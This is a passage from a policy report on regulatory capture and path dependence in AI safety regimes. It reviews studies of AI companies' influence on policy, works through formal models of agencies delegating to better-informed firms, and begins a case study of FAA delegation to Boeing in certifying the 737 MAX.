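# Regulatory capture and path dependence in AI safety regimes

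## What regulatory capture means and what has been found in AI policy

Governments have begun to write safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also rely on these companies for investment, tax revenue and knowledge of what the models can do. Some of the rules will turn out to be mistaken, since nobody has regulated such systems before. If a government learns that one of its rules is wrong, can it still change the rule while relying on the companies it regulates?

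The question is more pressing for AI than for slower-changing technologies such as elevators. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe a "pacing" problem, in which companies innovate faster than governments can respond through politics and bureaucracy. A rule that fits this year's models may not fit next year's, so a government that cannot revise its rules will soon have the wrong ones, even if it chose well at the start.

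### The terms

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because industry influenced those who make or enforce the rules. For example, a town's taxi committee might take its advice from drivers who already hold licences and issue no new ones for ten years. The drivers would do well, but passengers would wait an hour for a taxi.

Path dependence is a process in which earlier choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so that a rule can outlast the reasons for it. For example, engineers may design a safer electrical plug, but every kettle and lamp in the country has the old one, and each new kettle sold with it makes switching more expensive. A rule can likewise stay in place for decades without any company lobbying to keep it.

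Economic dependence is a government's or agency's need for the regulated firms' fees, taxes, investment, jobs or products. For example, a council that sets smoke limits for the only factory in town, and relies on the factory's taxes, can see the smoke but hesitates to act. Informational dependence is an agency's need for the regulated firms' data, expertise or access to do its work. For example, a restaurant inspector who visits once a year and judges the fridge by the kitchen's own temperature log may never find out that the fridge is warm.

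Both are easy to find in AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes governments that depend deeply on the large technology companies' infrastructure and treat AI as central to their growth plans. It also cites a report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. Writers with quite different politics agree about informational dependence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that warns against hasty AI legislation, lists the information gap between industry and regulators among the features that make AI prone to capture, along with fast innovation and concentrated resources. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that officials who cannot understand how a model works have to rely on the industry's experts when they draft the rules.

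Industry can also influence regulators through the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it oversees. Cultural capture occurs when officials adopt an industry's assumptions through shared background, networks or respect, without being paid to. For example, an official who has spent three years dealing with engineers she admires may come to share their view of which risks are serious, and she would not consider that lobbying.

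### Influence alone is not capture

This report follows the definition of regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from older social science. Capture occurs when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers, through some identifiable mechanism, produced that outcome. A bad law that results from a legislature's own carelessness is therefore not capture, and neither is a rule that a company persuaded a ministry to adopt if the rule serves the public.

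Regulators need some influence from industry, so heavy influence alone does not establish capture. An agency that refused to speak to AI companies would write rules about systems it had never seen, and for this reason Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. A former congressional staffer told them that a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials with a background in fighting cybercrime to a hearing. They brought real expertise, but legislators who wanted it also got points that suited the company.

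Both parts of the test are hard to apply, though. When Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, they collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but interviewees agreed less on the other goals, which included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. A rule that one person considers captured may therefore seem like a sensible balance to another. Causation is also hard to show. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture, and Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat his warning in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, their study of public comments to US agencies.

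Wei and colleagues sort harmful outcomes by whether the damage lies in a policy's content (rules too weak to protect anyone, or so demanding that only established companies can meet them), its enforcement (exceptions for particular firms), or the institutions (an underfunded agency, or a poor national law that displaces better state laws). Their examples do not include a rule that once served the public and stayed in force after it stopped doing so. Such a rule could meet both parts of the test if companies had blocked efforts to fix it. This is also the kind of capture that the opening question is about, and it is harder to spot than a bad new law because nothing visibly happens.

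### Rules too strict, or too weak

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture mean one of two opposite things.

The older complaint about regulatory capture is that companies obtain strict rules. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation, because a licence requirement or a costly standard keeps newcomers out. A few large companies each stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, and they can pay people to pursue it. Each member of the public loses only a little and hardly notices. *Law Proofing the Future* states the thesis that, over time, regulation comes to reflect the preferences of the concentrated industry. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI mean this version when they use the term.

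The R Street Institute adds a refinement by the economist Bruce Yandle, the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory. The name refers to laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, which Baptists supported out of conviction and which sent customers to bootleggers. On this reading, safety advocates are the Baptists of AI policy and large developers are the bootleggers. Compliance costs burden small firms more, so a large developer can benefit even from a rule that raises its own costs.

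Much of this criticism has targeted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state legislation that he said was hurting startups. The dispute seems to have begun with Anthropic's support for California's Senate Bill 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The bill imposes transparency duties on AI developers and protects whistleblowers, and no other major AI company backed it publicly. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*, replied that the company would have preferred a national standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry.

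The dispute grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. Sacks answered on 13 September in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. If they would not, he would regard the call for a slowdown as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made the Stigler argument itself, that Anthropic can afford heavy regulatory duties that a newcomer cannot.

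Amodei published a second essay at the end of November. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account on the conservative blog Hot Air, he proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed private organisations, and would let the government block a model's training as well as its release. Critics object that some likely evaluators, particularly the research organisation METR, have ties to Anthropic.

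Whether a company's leaders are sincere does little to settle the charge of regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin and concluded that Clark and Amodei mean what they say about the danger. He may well be right, but on the Bootlegger and Baptist account, a sincere company can still profit from a rule that drives its rivals out of business.

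Evidence about the market would bear on the incumbents' motive, but the critics contradict one another. R Street Institute argues that incumbents want protection because competition is fierce, with the technical lead having passed among five or six companies and another ten close behind. Sacks describes a duopoly that claims to be pulling away from everyone else, which would give it less need for protection. The market may have changed between the two accounts, but then the motive has changed too. The industry's history also counts somewhat against the charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. And Amodei's principles are proposals, so the two-part test can't be applied until a legislature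 adopts them and there is a policy outcome to assess.

The opposite complaint is that companies obtain weak rules, or none. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared this more. They talked about exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and duties that shift from the developers of a model to the businesses that deploy it. Interviewees said that companies had tried, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Birhane and colleagues repeat a similar charge, that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models grew weaker until the protections for human rights were optional.

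Only three of the 2024 interviewees discussed companies using rules against competitors. One thought that AI companies didn't need regulation to keep competitors out because they had yet to turn their products into a business. That is hard to argue about a company that, according to Hot Air, has since gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Another said that talk of regulatory barriers to entry makes no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument still has force at the frontier, where training costs alone keep most newcomers out, but less so for the startups that Sacks says he is worried about.

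The two complaints can also be true of the same rule. The former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new compliance spending while their competitors have to meet the same standard. Such a rule is weak for the companies whose practices it copies and strict for everyone else. Those companies would also have reason to oppose both tightening the rule, which would cost them money, and loosening it, which would help their rivals.

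Accusations of regulatory capture call for caution because, as Wei and colleagues note, companies make them against one another when it suits them. Their paper cites research on Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of the city's ride-for-hire trade. The taxi regulators may have been captured, but their loudest critics may have been selling a competing service.

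### What researchers have counted

Wei and colleagues did the earliest of the three main studies. In January and February 2024, they held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Kevin Wei, the first author, showed each interviewee a table of mechanisms of influence and asked what was missing and which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy at the time.

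Agenda-setting, in which companies try to steer which problems officials discuss and which standards they come to regard as normal, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees mentioned companies' published safety policies as an example, because legislators can use them as a template. Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, dinners) came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which companies fund researchers or lend them computing power and the researchers then shape what policymakers believe, came up in 10. Information management came up in 9, including the complaint that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The published abstract of *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* also reports that influence through the news media and status each came up in seven interviews. Status is the form of cultural capture in which officials defer to people of high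 technical or social standing.

The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Two of them independently raised Cédric O, a former French official who joined the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. Others did not think the problem was serious yet. Some expected it to grow once rules took effect, because companies would most want to hire the staff who had written the first AI rules.

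Most interviewees did not believe that anyone had captured US AI policy. People who cite the study tend to leave this finding out, and they should not. The counts measure how often a topic came up in a small, hand-picked group of people who had a list of topics in front of them. They do not measure how much lobbying or agenda-setting took place, or whether it worked.

The study is also limited by its timing, because in early 2024 no authority in the US, the UK or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts could not have seen a company resist changes to them. The closest account, from one grantmaker, concerned path dependence under older law. The grantmaker described how Facebook had allowed advertisers to target housing ads by race. Because enforcers did not understand what was happening, some rules went unenforced for as long as ten years. The grantmaker said each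 year made the lack of enforcement more normal, until companies had built their systems in ways that left no room for the old protections.

Birhane and colleagues looked for regulatory capture in news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to list the ways companies capture regulation, and they arrived at 27 mechanisms in five groups. Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found, for a total of 249 instances. The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16 of the 100) and that it is red tape (15).

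In a summary for the general public, Birhane and colleagues place all 100 articles around four events: the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. According to the paper, only 75 come from those periods, all of them from Reuters. The other 25 come from a pool of articles, deliberately focused on regulation and capture, that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. Lobbying appears in 40 per cent of the forum articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24 per cent and 5 per cent. These rates differ too much by source to show how common lobbying is.

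The coding was uncertain as well. Before conferring, the two readers of each article had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 cases out of 100 and had no mechanism in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is normal, but another pair of readers might have settled them differently.

The larger difficulty is what counts as an "instance". Outside public messaging, the most common mechanisms were companies' disregard for existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law and their self-serving interpretations of it. Much of this may be bad conduct, but it is not yet a policy outcome, so the 249 instances are not a count of captured rules. Birhane and colleagues state that their counts do not measure effects on regulation.

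One of their coding decisions affects how the data record economic dependence. A reader had marked a partnership between Mistral and the German defence startup Helsing as "economic coercion of government". The press had described the partnership as an attempt by Mistral to build closer ties with the German government. The group then restricted the coercion mechanism to explicit threats and dropped the mark. This was sensible for consistent coding, but it left no separate category for cases where a government is lenient with a company it needs and nobody has made a threat. Some of these cases may have ended up under "government adopting industry framing".

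In the newest study, released in November 2026, Tran and colleagues examined documents that companies sent to regulators. A US federal agency that plans a rule generally has to publish the proposal, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. The researchers gathered the comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After discarding very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664. They were checking for what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which well-resourced companies gain control by submitting more technical material than an agency can process.

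They found little sign of it. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same businesses, cited far more law and government material than their members did, so the two may divide the work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 organisations of several kinds produced more than half of all self-citations.

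This is good evidence against one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with citations, but weak evidence about whether agencies depend on companies for information. Agencies most lack the information that companies have not published, and citations nearly always point to material that is already public. A company can send two unsourced pages about how its own model behaves, and the agency may have no staff who can contradict them. Tran and colleagues interpret businesses' sparse citations as reliance on status and experience.

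They could not measure how the comments affected regulators, because many of the 40 proceedings had not led to a rule. The research they review on other US regulation is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text in response.

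All three groups of researchers looked for influence and found many attempts at it. None of them followed a single rule over the years to see whether it became harder to revise. That would require a rule in force, evidence that it was failing, and a record of who tried to change it, what delayed the change and what finally brought it about. The record would also need enough detail to distinguish companies' resistance from the cost of switching, as with wall sockets. AI law is too young to offer many such histories, but the rules for aircraft certification, bank capital, chemicals, drug review and nuclear power are old enough.

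## How dependence on companies could keep a rule in place

A safety rule may last for forty years because companies blocked every attempt to change it, because replacing it would have cost too much, or because nobody at the agency could write a better one. Social scientists have worked out each of these explanations in some detail, and we should expect to find different evidence in the histories depending on which is right.

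### Why an old safety test is hard to replace

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves the term "path dependence" for processes with "increasing returns", in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two thirds. By the time the urn holds a hundred balls, one more draw shifts the proportions by less than a percentage point. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict where, because that depends on luck in the first few draws.

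The economist Brian Arthur named four conditions that make technologies behave like the urn: large set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Douglass North applied them to institutions, and Pierson extended the argument to politics. All four would apply to a law that requires AI developers to run a fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities before they release a model:

- **Set-up costs.** The agency has bought secure computers, hired testers and spent two years agreeing on a pass mark. Running the old tests again costs little, while new tests would mean paying for most of this a second time.
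- **Learning.** Testers get faster and make fewer mistakes each year, and companies learn what to submit. A new test would make everyone a beginner again.
- **Coordination.** Other governments, insurers and large customers start to ask for the same results. A country that switches alone can no longer compare its results with theirs.
- **Expectations.** Companies that expect the tests to stay plan their release schedules around them, and this gives them a reason to want the tests to stay.

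Dependence on companies could keep a testing law in place even if its tests no longer detect anything dangerous. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that improvements in AI have already made several benchmarks obsolete, so a law could easily remain in force after its tests stop being useful. Keeping the old tests may still be sensible for a while. Pierson objects to calling the earlier spending "sunk costs", which economists tell people to ignore, because the equipment and skills it paid for still produce benefits that a replacement would have to match.

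He also argues that mistakes last longer in politics than in markets. A company with a bad product loses customers to its rivals, but an agency with a bad test has no rivals. The agency may not even know the test is bad, because a release without a disaster could mean that the test worked or that the model was harmless anyway. Politicians also tend to think short-term, and most legislatures make it easier to block a change than to pass one.

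The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that path dependence does much harm. They argued that it makes little sense to call a result inefficient if people chose as well as they could with what they knew. They also argued that when a better option is available, investors can profit by backing it early. Pierson answers that nobody can patent a better political institution or raise venture capital for one. I think he is right about that, but the critics' first point still matters for the histories. Keeping a rule that looks foolish now counts as a failure to revise it only if somebody could have known of a workable alternative at the time.

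A rule's legal form also affects how easily it can be removed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting duties on developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Fifteen months was too short for much to come to depend on the order, and revoking it took only the president's signature.

### Change that leaves the old rule standing

Rules also change without anyone repealing them. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen described two of the slower ways this happens. In layering, legislators keep the old rule and add a new one. For example, a parliament that can't agree to replace its outdated AI tests might add a separate test for cyberattacks. In conversion, officials use an existing rule for a new purpose. An agency might use a reporting duty written for large training runs to collect information about AI agents.

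Jacob Hacker, another political scientist, studied drift, in which a rule stays the same while circumstances change. A minimum wage fixed in dollars is a simple example, because inflation reduces its value without a vote. An AI law might cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the law won't cover them.

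Drift gives companies an easy way to weaken a rule. Repealing a safety law takes a public campaign and a majority, but a company can benefit from drift just by blocking an update, perhaps by asking for another consultation. Drift can also make a rule stricter. If computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will catch small developers whom the legislature never meant to cover, and they will then want an update.

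### When the agency knows less than the company

When a company has knowledge that an agency relies on, the agency can decide without that knowledge, ask the company for advice, or let the company decide. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of advice from an expert with a stake in the decision. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares taking such advice with letting the expert decide.

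Suppose the right strictness for a safety rule is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the company knows that value. The company wants the rule to be laxer than the right value by a small fixed amount, called its bias. The agency's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the right value, so large errors add much more to the loss than small ones.

An agency that decides blind should choose 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

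Asking the company helps less than one might expect. Suppose the company has a bias of 0.05, meaning it wants a rule 0.05 less strict than the right one. If the agency believed every report, the company would report a number 0.05 too low. The agency would learn to add 0.05, the company would shade its report further, and soon exact numbers would be meaningless. Crawford and Sobel showed that vague statements can be credible when exact ones are not. With this bias, the company can credibly make one of three statements: the right strictness is below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, or above 0.87. The agency then picks the middle of the stated range. If the right strictness is 0.9, the company wants 0.85. An honest report leads to 0.93, while claiming the middle range leads to 0.70, which is further from 0.85, so the company tells the truth. The agency's average loss falls to 0.016.

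If the agency lets the company decide, the rule is always 0.05 too lax. The loss is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss from taking advice. Delegation does better because the company uses everything it knows. This fits Dessein's general result that someone who knows less should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large compared with their uncertainty.

| Company's bias | Loss if the agency decides blind | Loss if it takes advice | Loss if it delegates |
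|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegation becomes a problem when the bias grows, perhaps because competition gets fiercer and each month of testing costs the company more. At a bias of 0.2, the agency loses sixteen times as much from delegation as it did at first. It should still keep delegating, because relying on the company's advice or deciding without any information would be worse. Deciding without information becomes the better choice only when the bias passes about 0.29. By then the company's advice is worthless, since it can't credibly tell the agency anything informative once the bias exceeds 0.25.

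The agency could solve its problem by hiring its own experts. But at a bias of 0.05, even perfect experts would have reduced its loss by only 0.0025, so it had little reason to hire any and reasonably chose to delegate. At a bias of 0.3, they would reduce its loss by 0.083, about thirty-three times as much, and the agency needs them at once. Neither model includes time, but if recruiting and training experts takes five years, the agency will spend those years choosing between two bad options because it delegated early on.

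A far-sighted agency would hire some experts in advance, in case the bias grows. If it saw a one in ten chance that the bias would jump from 0.05 to 0.3, the expected value of expertise would be about four times higher than if the bias were certain to stay at 0.05. The legislature would have to fund this, and Pierson's point about short time horizons makes me doubt that it would. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models an even harder case, in which an agency can barely build expertise of its own and learns about the field only by watching how a company regulates itself.

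Keeping the power to overrule may not make delegation safer for the agency. Dessein found that a veto typically leaves the less informed side worse off than full delegation does, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Keeping final approval may not help much either. In *Accept or Reject*, a model of yes-or-no approvals, an uninformed decision-maker who follows an expert's recommendation gets the same outcome as one who delegates. An agency could therefore sign every certificate itself and still depend on the company as much as if it had delegated the job.

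The case for delegation also depends on the company already knowing the answer. In some later models, the expert must work to find it, and advice can then work better than delegation even when the expert's bias is small. AI developers are often in this position. Kolt and colleagues write that technologists cannot reliably predict what their systems will be able to do. A government that delegates testing to a developer may therefore accept the developer's bias and gain little knowledge in return.

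### When the agency needs the company to do well

An agency may know exactly how dangerous a product is and still choose a weak rule. The following example is this report's own illustration and comes from no published model. Suppose that the right strictness is 0.8 and the agency knows it. Strict rules also cost the agency something, perhaps because its budget comes from company fees or because ministers want the investment. It chooses the strictness *s* that makes this total as small as possible:

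(*s* − 0.8)² + 0.4*s*

The first term is the harm from getting safety wrong, and the second is the burden that strictness places on the agency. The total is smallest where 2(*s* − 0.8) + 0.4 = 0, which gives *s* = 0.6. The agency therefore sets the rule 0.2 too low, even though it has perfect information and no company has lied to it or contacted it.

Independent measurement would completely fix the delegation problem, because an agency that can measure the right strictness doesn't need the company's knowledge. It wouldn't directly help this agency, which already knows the right strictness. The remedy here has to either reduce the 0.4, for instance by funding the agency from general taxation, or give the decision to somebody to whom the 0.4 doesn't apply. Measurement might still help indirectly if the agency had to publish the results, because voters could then see the gap between 0.8 and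 0.6.

The same example can produce a rule that never changes. Suppose the technology becomes more dangerous, so the right strictness rises from 0.8 to 1, while the industry grows and the price of strictness rises from 0.4 to 0.8. An agency that recalculates its best choice will choose 0.6 again. The agency has reviewed the rule conscientiously, but the harm term has grown from 0.04 to 0.16. This is drift, and it occurs without any switching costs.

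Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, argues that AI policy may go this way. Governments can learn about many of AI's harms only by letting people use it. Callander describes a race between this learning and the industry's growth, because the industry turns its market power into political power. By the time policymakers know the right rule, they may no longer be able to impose it. An industry's political strength depends on how many votes its workers and suppliers have, where those voters live, how sympathetic the public is and how much money the industry has. As a warning, he cites the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

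A government might want the industry to succeed for strategic as well as financial reasons. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that the current US administration regards the industry as critical to the country's lead in AI and to its military dominance.

Callander adds that politics can lock in the technology as well. The first companies to enter a market are also the first to gain political influence, which they can use to lobby for standards that suit their technical approach. Later companies know this and copy the leaders' approach to avoid being shut out, so better approaches may go untried. If the safety tests are designed for one kind of model, this lock-in would make the tests harder to replace.

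His remedies include giving a specific agency authority over AI before the industry is strong, and separating the parts of the industry that have the money from the parts that have the jobs. He also hopes that companies in a divided industry would reveal more of what they know as they lobby against one another. But he and H. Li found, in work he cites, that market competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get information about harms from companies. The chapter has no data and no formal model of its own, so its argument about the race is plausible but still needs evidence. Kolt and colleagues give a separate reason for acting early: harm from AI may spread through connected systems too fast for a late intervention to contain it. This reason would hold even if companies had no political power.

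### Why a lasting rule may not be a captured one

An old rule has not necessarily survived because companies depend on it. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that once large companies complied with US limits on cotton dust in factories, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014) criticise this example in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, replying that a rule may also survive through inertia, because institutions such as the Senate filibuster make any change difficult, or because the public supports it.

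Like Wei and colleagues, they want evidence that industry influence moved policy away from the public interest. They also ask anyone claiming capture to state what the public interest is, in terms others could refute, and to show that the industry intended the change. By that standard, the agency that chose 0.6 was not captured, because no company did anything. I accept that verdict, but the public still gets the weaker rule, so looking only for capture would miss some of the harm from economic dependence.

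A statute offers one measure of the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that capture happens when special interests push policy away from what the legislature intended. This measure works well when an agency ignores its mandate, but badly in cases of drift, when the statute itself may be out of date.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has made the rule worse but it is still better than none. In the example above, having no rule would produce a harm of 0.64, against 0.04 for the weakened rule, so abolishing the rule would do much more harm than keeping it. But being better than no rule is a low standard, and a rule could meet it for decades while a much better replacement went unused.

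The evidence in Moss and Carpenter's book suggests that strong capture is rare. Their *Conclusion* describes a study of the US radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, which scholars had long treated as a favour to existing stations. The study found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and listeners and manufacturers had also supported the refusal. Moss and Carpenter also discuss Nolan McCarty's work, which showed that in complex fields decisions can appear to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because regulators need information from the industry. The remedy depends on whether the problem is collusion or this need for information. Splitting oversight among several agencies makes it harder for a company to collude with any one of them, but each agency may then have fewer experts and rely more on the industry.

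Reiss (2014) argues that the word "capture" stigmatises close relationships that bring real benefits, since companies are readier to share what they know with a friendly regulator. The delegation model partly supports her. At a bias of 0.05, officials who have come to share the company's view entirely, and so choose whatever it would choose, do better for the public than officials who keep their distance and rely on advice. At 0.3, they do worse than officials who know nothing. Friendliness is therefore a good policy only while the two sides want nearly the same thing, and friendly officials may be badly placed to notice when that stops.

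Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg (2018), in *Beyond regulatory capture*, question how studies of capture treat expertise. In the models above, the company has the knowledge and the agency either gets it or doesn't. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that regulators and companies can produce expertise together. If so, close cooperation could make an agency more capable each year, and the account of the agency that delegated work and forgot how to do it would be wrong, or would at least describe an avoidable outcome.

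### What the histories should show

If a lack of knowledge kept a rule in place, officials should have been unaware of the problem or unable to judge it. They should have responded to outside measurements fairly quickly, in about the time it takes to hire and train people. Delegation should also have continued despite several signs that it was working badly, as it does in the model at a bias of 0.2. And if Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg are right, some agencies should have gained expertise while they cooperated.

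If economic dependence kept the rule in place, the record should look different. The agency's files would contain the right answer years before the rule changed, and further studies would have made little difference. The agency would also have found it easier to loosen the rule than to tighten it. The rule should have changed when the government needed the companies less, or when leaving it alone became politically harder than changing it. If the government still needed the companies as much, the new rule should have weakened again once public attention moved on.

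Ordinary switching costs should have slowed both loosening and tightening of the rule, even when companies wanted the change. Companies that had already paid to comply might have opposed either one.

Disasters will make these explanations hard to tell apart. Moss and Carpenter report that US mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised accidents. They also report that Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after press coverage of the contamination at Love Canal. Officials can learn something new from an accident, but it can also become too damaging for them to keep ignoring what they already knew. The best evidence is therefore what the agency wrote before the accident.

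## Aircraft certification: the FAA and Boeing

For more than fifty years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States, has let aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its work. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. By the time the FAA certified the aircraft, it had handed most of the certification work to Boeing's staff.

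The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what went wrong. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report relies largely on emails and other investigators' work to show who knew what, so the objection matters mainly for the committee's claims about motives.

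### How Boeing employees approve Boeing aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA before airlines can fly a new design. Under delegation, the process works like this:

1. The FAA authorises the company to run a unit of designees, employees who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them and appointed them itself.
2. Boeing writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules.
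3. The FAA decides which plans to keep for its own engineers and which to give to the designees. It should keep anything new or critical to safety.
4. Boeing runs the tests and analyses, and a designee decides whether the results comply.
5. The FAA reviews the designees' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the certificate.

The FAA can delegate more certification work to a manufacturer as a project goes on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, it had delegated 79 of 91.

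The FAA delegates partly because it has few engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned after the crashes, counted 24 engineers, only six of them senior, in the office that oversaw Boeing and its 1,500 designees. It also found just two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. Boeing's employees know the design far better than any outsider could, and this matters more as aircraft become more complex. Boeing also pays the designees' salaries, so the government doesn't have to.

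The disadvantage is that Boeing also supervises the designees. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA created the present system in 2005 and had it fully in place by 2009. It put Boeing's managers between the designees and the FAA's experts, and the FAA received fewer routine enquiries, as it had wanted. But a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old designees expected to lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that the new system had removed this check. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the designees who replied had perceived undue pressure.

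### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

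Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Several designees knew about it but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

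In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software. They worried that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions. They decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A designee agreed to the plan.

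Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. Its lawyer told the committee in 2020 that employees had disclosed the software to the FAA many times and had called it new. The committee accepts that the FAA knew MCAS existed. But most of the agency did not understand what the software could do, especially after Boeing changed it.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

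The FAA at first reserved approval of the main safety analysis covering MCAS for its own engineers. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated the approval to the designees. The next month it rejected a second relevant analysis that needed corrections, then let the designees approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

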